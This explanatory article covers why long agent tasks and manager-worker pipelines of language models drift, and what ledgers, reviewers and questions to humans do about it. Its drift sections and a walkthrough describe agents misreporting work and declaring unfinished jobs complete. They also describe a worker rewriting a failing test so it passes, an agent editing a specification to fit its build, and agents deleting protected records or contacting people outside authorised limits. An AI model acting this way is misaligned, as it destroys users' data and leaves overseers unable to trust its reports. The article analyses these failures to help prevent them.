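# Long tasks run by teams of language models: why they drift off course, and what manager models and questions to humans do about it

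## What a long task is for a language model, and what counts as drift

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop: the model picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and picks again. Agents now take on whole projects, alone or in teams where one model manages and others do the work. A single job can last longer than a human working day. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every line.

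Long runs also fail in ways that short ones don't. An agent may lose track of a decision made hours earlier, report a half-finished job as done, or build something nobody asked for. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap*, their name for the gap between what a model can do in one step and what it reliably finishes over many. They consider this gap the main obstacle to durable real-world use of agents. People who hand work to agents need to know why an agent goes off course, whether a manager model keeps it on course, and when it is worth interrupting a human to ask.

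### The loop, the window and the summary

For example, a volunteer at a library that lends tools might ask an agent to build a small booking website. Her request is short: let members log in and reserve tools by the day, keep all the data in one database file, never delete old loan records, and write a test for every feature.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, the *harness*, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the volunteer's request. The model replies with either a message to her or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, such as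 "The booking site is ready." That message ends the turn, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether the site works.

A harness also stores files, retries failed commands and starts other agents if the project uses them. Chen and colleagues report as a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

Every pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, and the *context window* limits how much text a model can take in at once. Model makers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's output counts toward it. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages of text. The window in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages. Building a booking site could still fill it, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls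 in a single turn, as Bolin points out, and every file it opens and every page of test output stays in the prompt.

Performance also falls well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this partly to the model relating every token to every other. That makes n² pairs for n tokens, so ten times the text makes a hundred times as many pairs. Models also see fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, so there is no obvious moment at which a user would notice it.

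When the record gets too long, the harness can *compact* it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Codex does this automatically when the record passes a set number of tokens. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

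The volunteer's rule about loan records could be lost at this point. It mattered on the first morning but didn't come up in the next 200 steps, so a summary that keeps whatever is useful for the current bug may leave it out. Chen and colleagues, citing a paper titled "Governance Decay", write that compaction can silently erase constraints that never come up until the agent violates them. The user may not be able to check whether the rule was kept. In Codex, for example, the compacted record now includes an encrypted item that stands in for the old conversation.

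One safeguard is to keep the full record outside the window. The system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* writes every event to a permanent log, and the agent can reread parts of it. But the log helps only if the agent checks it, and an agent whose summary has lost the rule about loan records has little reason to search for such a rule.

The alternative to compaction is to wipe the window and start a fresh agent on the same project with a written handoff. Notes published by the conference AI Engineer (2026) describe a harness that does this. A first agent turns the request into files: a list of features, flags that record whether each feature passes its tests, a progress file, a start-up script and a version history of the code. Every later session begins by finding its working directory and reading the progress so far. This kind of plan and progress record is called a *ledger*, and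 teams with a manager rely heavily on ledgers. The rule about loan records survives if the first agent wrote it into those files. Anthropic, which has built harnesses both ways, says that compaction preserves continuity, while a fresh start gives a clean slate but makes everything depend on the handoff.

### Steps, text and memory

"Long" can refer to several things, and Chen and colleagues complain that the literature conflates them. The number of actions a job requires is a property of the task, the amount of text that fits in one pass is a property of the model, and whether decisions carry over from one session to the next depends on the system around the model.

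Any of these can change without the others. The booking site might take 400 actions and still need only a small context window, if the harness summarizes aggressively enough. Answering one question about a 2,000-page contract needs a very large window but few actions. A system with a very large window can still start each day with no memory of earlier work. *You don't need long context* (2026) adds the condition that later actions in a long-horizon task depend on what earlier ones found or produced. Sorting a thousand unrelated emails takes many steps but doesn't meet this condition, because a bad decision about email 12 doesn't affect email 13.

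If the agent breaks the loan-records rule at step 300, the cause could be the number of steps or the amount of text that has built up over them. The two can't be told apart in an ordinary run, because both grow together. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates them by having the agent perform the same operations, such as a series of updates to account balances, in different settings. Normally the agent gets one instruction per turn and sees the full history. One variant keeps the same turns but cuts the history short, so any improvement would point to the accumulated text as the cause. Another gives the agent all the operations in a single turn, and an improvement there would point to the step-by-step process.

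Bigger windows therefore only partly solve the problem. Anthropic, the model's maker, describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improving its work with its own notes. The model's window on paid plans holds 500,000 tokens, so a run of that length on those plans has to go through several compactions or restarts and depends in large part on memory.

In reports on AI progress, a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how many steps the model takes. A job that takes a person one day might take an agent forty actions or four thousand.

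### What drift is

Drift is an agent's growing departure, during a run, from instructions it had and could have followed. In the tool-library project, for example, the agent might archive old loans on the first day and delete a few on the second to speed up the calendar page. By the third day, the reporting feature and its tests might assume that no loan older than a month exists.

The instructions an agent has to follow go beyond the opening request. *Harness-IF* (2026) distinguishes six sources of instructions for a coding agent, including the platform's built-in defaults, the developer's system prompt, tool descriptions and the project's own files. Instructions from different sources can conflict. Compliance is also better judged one instruction at a time than for all of them together. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) did this for the instruction files that coding agents read and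 found that compliance was strongly bimodal, high for one cluster of instructions and low for another. An average for the whole file therefore describes few of the instructions in it.

"Could have followed" excludes cases where the model didn't have the information. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the remaining cases, using the term *state drift* for when a model has the current fact in its window but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. It would be state drift if the volunteer changed the maximum loan from 7 days to 10 and the agent's code kept enforcing 7 with both messages in the window. On 306 questions where the prompt contained every fact needed, one model failed 36, and judge models from two families agreed that 16 of those failures were state drift. Human annotators tended to find less of it than the judge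 models did, so 16 is best treated as an upper limit. The numbers are small and come from a question-answering test in which the model built nothing, but they show that a model can have a rule in its window and still not apply it.

A formal version appears in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026). Let G be the set of all runs that would count as faithful to the task. A run with steps x₁, x₂, … drifts at step d if two things hold:

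- before d it matches some faithful run g in G, so that xᵢ ≡ gᵢ for every i < d;
- from d onward it cannot keep matching any of them, so that for every g in G there is some i ≥ d with xᵢ ≢ gᵢ.

The steps after d need not all look wrong. An agent may return to sensible work for a while before going off course again, and someone who checks during that time will see nothing wrong. The formula also doesn't require the deviation to grow, so a single bad step satisfies it unless G includes runs that slip and recover.

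Drift does seem to grow during a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tracked tool calls that left the canonical path to a solution and found that each one made the next call more likely to stray too. The effect was somewhat stronger in runs that eventually failed (an estimated 0.247) than in runs that succeeded (0.207). The paper also tested and rejected the idea that failing runs take one wrong turn early on. Leaving the canonical path isn't the same as disobeying an instruction, so these results are evidence about how departures accumulate, not about disobedience itself.

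An agent can widen a job without drifting. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), an agent fixing a login bug is still on task if it updates a related security library, but has drifted if it starts tuning unrelated database queries. This kind of drift, in which a different objective takes over, is usually called *goal drift*, and researchers can provoke it in experiments.

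### What only looks like drift

Two members can reserve the same drill for the same Saturday because the agent wrote "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to". This is an ordinary mistake, since the agent was trying to do what the volunteer asked. Repeating the run helps somewhat to tell such mistakes from drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to see whether agents overstepped their permissions. Tasks that produced drift at least once produced it in about 83 to 86% of runs on average. Random slips don't recur that often, but mistakes caused by a gap in the model's knowledge would, so a repeated failure still needs to be compared with the actual instructions.

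Another run ends with the agent reporting that the site is finished. The login works, but the booking page is an empty template. The agent stopped early, though it may have followed every rule until then. Early stopping can have a specific cause. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work as it neared the point where it estimated its context window would end. Compaction alone did not fix this, but fresh starts did. The behaviour was gone in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's engineers called the restarts, by then unnecessary, "dead weight". A failure that disappears with one change of model probably has a different cause from one that persists across many.

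Wrong guesses are the hardest case to distinguish from drift. Nobody told the agent how long a member may keep a tool, so it settles on thirty days, but the volunteer wanted seven. To her this looks the same as drift, because the site does something she didn't want, but the agent had no instruction to depart from. *AM-Bench* (2026) studied this by leaving a constraint out of the agent's task. In 77.5% of runs the agent finished the job but broke the missing constraint, and in another 17.8% it broke the constraint without finishing. Those runs shouldn't count as disobedience. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents 69 families of software-operations tasks, each in 32 wordings, and accordingly scores acting on the wrong target separately from asking, refusing or deferring. Usage isn't settled, though. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns of "ambiguity-driven drift" when a prompt omits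 constraints, which mixes wrong guesses with drift.

The right fix depends on which kind of failure occurred. If the agent had a clear rule and dropped it, asking the volunteer more questions wastes her time, because she has already answered. Repeating the rule, storing it outside the context window, or checking the work against it might help. If she never gave a rule, there is none to repeat, so someone has to ask her or she has to write a fuller brief.

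Real projects tend to have both problems at once. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put sustained pressure on an agent that emails a firm's contacts, and varied only how clearly the agent's purpose was specified. Replacing a vague purpose with a specific one reduced the number of runs in which the agent contacted people outside the permitted group from 13 of 15 to 4 of 15. But in all 15 runs of each version, the agent at some point searched for contacts without applying one of the authorised limits.

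Several kinds of evidence bear on these problems, each with different strengths and limits. Arithmetic about repeated steps gives a prediction of how fast success should fall as tasks get longer, which researchers can test against real runs. Controlled experiments can establish causes, because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but they mostly use short, artificial tasks. Annotated records of failed runs show which failures occur in more realistic work, though the labels depend on the annotator and the records can't show what would have happened under a different set-up. Builders' reports cover runs of days or weeks that hardly anyone can afford to repeat under controlled conditions, but each is a single case, often from a company with a product to sell. Usage records cover very large numbers of sessions and show how often agents ask questions and people interrupt, but can't by themselves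 show which questions were worth the interruption.

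## How pipelines of managers and workers are built

The volunteer at the tool library could hand her booking site to a single agent or to a team. In a team, one agent, the *manager*, plans and assigns the work, and other agents, the *workers*, each carry out a piece of it. In some products, the manager is called an orchestrator, a lead or a planner. People usually use a team to keep any one agent's context window from filling up. Each worker starts with a nearly empty window and a small job, and the manager reads short reports instead of every file and error message. Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, from June 2026, recommends separate agents with narrow goals partly to counter the goal drift that compaction can cause.

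A worker has little information beyond what the manager gives it. A team replaces one long record with many short handovers, and any of them can leave out a rule.

### From fixed roles to a manager that replans

The early systems copied the structure of a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gave five agents fixed jobs, done in sequence. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, and an architect turns that document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager then divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a tester writes tests for it.

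These agents exchange documents in set formats instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues worried that messages would get garbled as they passed from one agent to the next, as in the game of telephone. All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs and starts once everything it depends on has arrived. The engineer agent also runs its own code and gets up to three attempts to fix what fails, which raised the pass rate on one set of short Python problems by 5.4 percentage points.

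*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also organizes its agents like a company, but has them talk to each other. Design, coding and testing still follow a fixed order. Within each phase, an instructor agent and an assistant agent discuss one small job until they agree on a result, and only that result goes to the next phase. This keeps the agents' contexts short, but the reasons for a decision are not passed on.

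Qian and colleagues noticed that the assistant often produced faulty code when its instructions were vague, so they had it ask for specifics first, such as the exact name of a software component. But the assistant asks the instructor, which is another model. If the volunteer never said how long a member may keep a drill, the instructor doesn't have that information either.

Each group's system did best in its own tests. Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT completed 100% of its tasks, while Qian and colleagues found that only 41% of MetaGPT's programs ran, against 88% of ChatDev's. We can learn little about drift from either figure, since a program can run without errors and still break a rule. Qian and colleagues also scored how well the code matched the request by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, but a booking site that deletes old loans would probably score about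 as well on this measure as one that keeps them.

Both systems fix the order of work in advance, so an early misreading tends to carry through to every later step. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports a small example from a rerun of MetaGPT, in which files ended up where the architect's design had put them instead of where the task required them. Each agent had worked from the previous agent's output without going back to the task itself.

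### Magentic-One's two loops

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed order with a manager that can change its plan. The system, built at Microsoft, has four workers. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code, and one runs the code and contains no language model. The manager only gives instructions. Fourney and colleagues compare how it directs the web worker to telephone technical support, where the expert can't touch the customer's computer.

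The outer loop starts when the request arrives. The manager first fills in a *task ledger* with the facts it was given, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. For the booking site, the ban on deleting loan records would go under given facts and a thirty-day loan period under guesses. The manager then reads a description of each worker and adds a step-by-step plan that names a worker for every step. Agents don't have to follow the plan exactly.

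The inner loop carries out the plan one instruction at a time. In each round the manager looks at the task ledger and the current conversation and answers five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What should that worker be told or asked?

The answers form the *progress ledger*. If the first answer is yes, the loop ends. Otherwise the chosen worker gets its instruction, acts and reports back, and the next round begins.

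Each round in which the team repeats itself or makes no progress adds one to a stall counter. When the counter rises above a limit, set at two in the experiments, the manager leaves the inner loop, considers what might have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts, so the new attempt depends on what was recorded in the ledger. The cycle repeats until the manager judges the task complete or the run reaches a limit on time or attempts. The manager then reports an answer or, failing that, its best guess.

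The stall counter can catch a worker that keeps trying the same failed web search, but not a team that makes steady progress on the wrong thing. Only the first of the five questions compares the work with the request, and a manager that no longer takes the rule about loan records into account could mistakenly answer yes.

Fourney and colleagues tested the design on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, file reading and coding. Performance fell by 31% when they replaced the manager with a simpler one that only chose which agent would speak next. The simpler manager had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or explicit instructions for the workers, so the result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the ledgers contributed.

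The full system still had trouble with the problems it was built to handle. Fourney and colleagues used a model to label errors in the logs. The most common label was for agents that kept repeating actions that weren't working, and the second most common was for work accepted without enough checking. These runs took tens of minutes at most, so they are weak evidence about projects that last for days.

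### What builders choose now

Many 2026 products keep the manager and some form of ledger. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent, a set of workers, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. Tasks are pending, in progress or completed, and a task that depends on another stays locked until that one is completed. The lead can assign tasks, or workers can take the next free one. The feature is experimental and off by default. CodeBuddy's *Agent Teams* describes much the same arrangement in another company's coding tool.

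A script can hold the plan in place of a manager model. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, the model writes a script that starts the workers, repeats steps and stores intermediate results. According to Anthropic, only the final answer enters the manager's context window. In 2024, Fourney and colleagues suggested something similar as a stricter alternative to their own loop. A script will run the same check on the fortieth task as on the first, which a model may not do, but the script will also follow a bad plan to the end unless it includes a way to stop early.

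Some builders have moved away from teams with roles. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports on talks by several of them. David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, advised against role play and uses one agent with one set of instructions for nearly every job at the company. Clement Pang, who built an open-source system called Intent for running many agents, has made specialist roles and delegation optional and lets the model decide when to use them.

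When a project is too large for one manager, that manager can appoint others. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, prefers two "feature leads" with two or three workers each over six workers under one manager, because the top manager then deals with only two agents. The coding company Cursor also separates planners from workers in its long runs. Each extra layer of managers adds another handover between the user and the agent that writes the code. Products tend to limit this delegation. Workers in a Claude Code team can't start teams of their own, and CodeBuddy allows five levels of nesting and, by default, 200 new agents per session.

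Running workers in parallel saves time when their jobs are independent. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five workers for most teams. For steps that depend on one another, or edits to the same file, it recommends a single session or helpers that report to it. Two workers who edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. A harness can prevent this by giving each worker its own copy of the project (a *worktree*), but any conflicts between their changes then appear when the copies are merged. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, Claude Code's teams don't use separate copies, so someone has to divide the files among the workers beforehand.

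Workers also need a way to share what they find. In one of Osmani's examples, the worker on the search service messages the worker on the search page about the format the results will have. This is fast and spares the manager a message, but the agreement may exist only in those two workers' context windows. Pang's system keeps a specification outside the agents' context windows, where every agent can read, search and edit it. That protects the specification from compaction, but not from an agent that edits a requirement to match what it has built.

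A ledger can also record too little. The one in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has four fields: an ID, a task, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending item has an owner, and the fixed fields make it harder for an agent to pass off vague claims as progress. But an agent could mark the calendar page as complete in such a ledger whether or not the page deletes old loans. The status may also be wrong. Anthropic warns that workers in Claude Code sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

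The manager may also stop too early. Anthropic notes that a lead sometimes declares the work finished while tasks are still open, and advises users to tell the lead to keep going. Intent's harness handles this by prompting the model whenever a finished task has unlocked new ones.

The agent that did the work is a poor choice to check it. Anthropic says that Claude tends to favour its own results when asked to judge them. Osmani suggests one read-only reviewer for every three or four builders, run whenever a task is completed. In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Tuggle and Chan (2026) fact-check a report with verifier and skeptic agents working in parallel. Pang found that reviewers who had never seen the original discussion regularly spotted options the first agent had missed. But this lack of context is a weakness if nobody has told the reviewer about the loan records.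 A harness can also run fixed tests and keep a task open until they pass. These tests don't rely on any model's memory, but they cover only the rules that someone has written tests for.

Builders also differ on when to replace an agent. In Intent, a worker with a long record can brief a new worker and then stop, which avoids compaction. Osmani limits each worker to eight attempts, makes it reflect on what failed before each retry, and gives the job to a new agent if the worker is stuck on the same error for three or more attempts.

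Some agents have no final task. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a run that lasts for days from an agent whose identity outlives any one job. The second kind, often called "always-on", is asleep most of the time, as Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. Messages, schedules and background jobs send events to an inbox. The agent wakes to handle an event, records what happened and goes back to sleep. The inbox prevents two simultaneous events from starting competing runs and preserves events through a crash. The design also has timers, memory, permissions and an outbox for results.

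Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes a similar approach, in which a restart preserves stored data and schedules but erases anything held only in working memory. Each time an always-on agent wakes, it therefore relies on what it saved earlier.

### How a question reaches a human

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adapts Magentic-One so that the user is a member of the team. If the request is unclear, the manager first asks the user a question. It then shows the user a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. If the manager has to replan later, the user must approve the new plan too.

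During the work, the manager can assign a step to the user as it would to any worker. It follows a short description of when to do this, which mainly requires the other agents to try their best first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone. The rule suits an agent that is stuck, for example at a CAPTCHA, but it gives an agent that has settled on a thirty-day loan period no obvious reason to ask.

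Approval gates, by contrast, depend on the action rather than the agent's uncertainty. Magentic-UI's developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval for actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but not for those that never are, such as scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate model judges whether approval is needed.

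Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 GAIA tasks. It completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, another language model that had notes on how to solve each task. The system asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

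They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences, and several wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. Two preferred to get all the questions at once. Half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. People in this small group objected more to approving trivial actions than to saying what they wanted.

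Claude Code offers similar channels, but its workers have less access to the user. A worker can start in a read-only mode and write a plan before it changes anything. When Osmani described this in March 2026, the lead reviewed the plan, and in his demonstration it rejected one that left out a database change. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The worker's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, and any prompts appear in the lead's session for the user to answer. These prompts let the user decide whether the agent may run a command, but not whether the plan is what they want.

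Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user a question. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness removes this tool from subagents, the workers that do a side task and return a summary, unless they start as a copy of the main conversation. A worker without the tool has to send its question to the manager, which then has to recognize that only the user can answer, ask her, and send the answer back. The manager could also answer the question itself. Claude Code doesn't let one agent's message count as the user's permission for an action, but a manager can still, without asking the user, tell a worker that loans last thirty days.

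In a Claude Code team, the user can also open any worker's session and write to it directly, which helps if she knows something is wrong. Cramer thinks human attention is now the limiting factor, and his agent at Sentry instead sends its questions and finished work to an inbox for people to go through.

### One rule on its way through a team

Suppose the volunteer gives her request to a manager with three coding workers. It includes the rule never to delete old loan records.

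The first risk comes when the manager splits the task. It creates one job for the database and login, one for the calendar and one for a page showing each member's loan history. The rule applies to all three, but the manager includes it only in the database job because the database holds the records.

Next the manager writes the briefs. In Claude Code, workers don't receive the manager's conversation. They get the brief and usually the project's standing instructions, though some built-in research workers start without those instructions. The manager asks the calendar worker for a page that loads quickly, but the brief doesn't include the rule about old loans. If the standing instructions don't include it either, the worker never sees the rule.

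While *doing the work*, the calendar worker finds that years of old loans slow the page down, so it writes a clean-up job that deletes any loan older than a month. By the definition used earlier, this worker hasn't drifted, because it never had the rule. The team as a whole has drifted, since the manager received the rule and could have helped by including it in the worker's brief.

Then the worker *reports back* that the calendar loads in under a second and all its tests pass. Both statements are true, but the worker leaves out the clean-up job, which seemed a minor detail. This counts as a good round in the progress ledger, so the stall counter stays at zero.

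The last risk is in *merging*. The history worker tested its page with a loan from last year, in a separate copy of the project. Once the manager combines the page with the clean-up job, the job deletes that loan and the test fails. This failure is the team's best chance to notice the mistake, but an agent told to get the tests passing might change the test to use a loan from last week. The tests then pass, and a manager that checks the result against its own task list will find every item complete.

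To prevent this, the manager could have copied the rule word for word into every brief, or the harness could have run a protected test for old loans after each task. Neither would have caught the guessed thirty-day loan period. The volunteer could have corrected that by reviewing the plan, but only if the plan included the number and not just a step like "create the loans table".

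## What the arithmetic of repeated steps predicts

Suppose the booking site takes 100 steps, one bad step ruins it, and nobody repairs anything. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes the site about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time.

The formula also gives a half-life, the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run drops to one half. Solving pⁿ = ½ gives n = ln ½ / ln p, which is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Making errors ten times rarer therefore lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of a clean run, even though a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

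### METR's time horizons

The formula is hard to apply directly because a "step" has no fixed size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length in human working time instead. It has agents attempt about 230 tasks several times each and fits a curve to the results. On this curve the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

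METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and explains that the interval is so wide because the model already solves nearly everything in the task suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that measuring such capabilities is becoming more difficult.

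METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, not of someone who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

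The human times are rough as well. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

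Horizons in ordinary work may be much shorter than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of those results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam's benchmark figures are reconstructions, not METR measurements. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

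### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested a very simple explanation of METR's early data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would take. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

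A constant failure rate predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. This is close to a third because three consecutive stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³). The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for a 12-hour half-life.

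METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his prediction, given the noise. His curve fitted six agents about as well as METR's did and used one adjustable number per agent instead of two, though he made no formal statistical comparison.

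A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. It would put the model's 80% horizon at almost four hours, but METR's figures imply little more than one. Part of the gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which distort METR's curve. When METR treated every task under 15 minutes as solved, the 50% horizon became about 9 hours and the 80% horizon just over 2 hours. The 80% horizon was still less than a third of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about a third.

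Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a reanalysis that used the more flexible curve exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is less than 1. Estimates of k for agents cluster around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 15% as long as the 50% horizon. Agents do better than Ord's first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

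The 99% horizon is probably the most important number for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight. Ord notes that it is a twentieth as long under the newer curve as under METR's, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

### Repairs, linked errors and hard tasks

The basic formula assumes that errors are permanent, that steps don't affect one another, and that all tasks are equally hard per step, none of which is quite true.

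An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it repairs some of its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine errors in ten performs like one that is right 99.9% of the time, so its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. However, it can't repair every error. An agent can use a failed test to work out where to look, but it can't recover the old loans if it has deleted them and no backup exists.

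People's success rates may fall more slowly on long tasks because people are better at repairing their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord points out that pooling people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

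Linked errors can make the curve fall faster. An agent's earlier mistakes stay in its record and can lead to more, as *Capable but Unreliable* found for tool calls. A step can also become harder just because it is part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. A small open model attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 problems, eight times each, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long runs.

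Failures then became more frequent in the second half. The share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below what a constant failure rate would give. In a follow-up on the same model, most of the loss on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from the request for more answers. A second model had a bigger loss on its shared steps. These models did sums in a single reply, with no tools or tests to catch errors, so the size of the effect may be different for coding agents. But the results show that p can depend on n, in which case pⁿ is too optimistic.

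When failures cluster in some tasks, the curve bends the other way. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time in half of an agent's tasks and 98% of the time in the other half. At 100 steps, the agent finishes 52% of tasks overall. A single failure rate fitted to that result would predict 7% at 400 steps, but the true figure is 34%, because the easier tasks still succeed about two times in three. The per-step failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

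Successes and failures do cluster by task. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not guarantee that a second attempt will work, since the task may be one that the agent always fails.

METR's curve alone can't separate these effects. Zhao proves that when β is below 1, that is, when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task. Claude Opus 4.6 is in that range, so Ord's revised conclusion isn't secure either. Repeated runs of the same task help only if the opening of a long task is as hard as the same work done as a short task, which wasn't true in Zhao's experiment.

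*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. Under this model, a two-day task is like one stronger opponent rather than two one-day opponents in a row. The model explains METR's data about as well as the chain-of-steps model does, so long tasks may not behave like chains of steps. This matters for teams because cutting a task into pieces helps less if one piece contains all the difficulty.

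A task's length is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. Chen and colleagues list whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open question, and so far none of these models predicts it well enough to use in planning a project.

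### What a checking manager is worth

If the project is split among ten workers, each with a 5% chance of getting its piece wrong, and any surviving error ruins the result, the project fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The benefit of adding a manager depends almost entirely on how well it checks the work. A manager that catches and corrects 80% of errors reduces each worker's error rate to 1% and the project's failure rate to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If it catches only 20%, the project still fails about 34% of the time.

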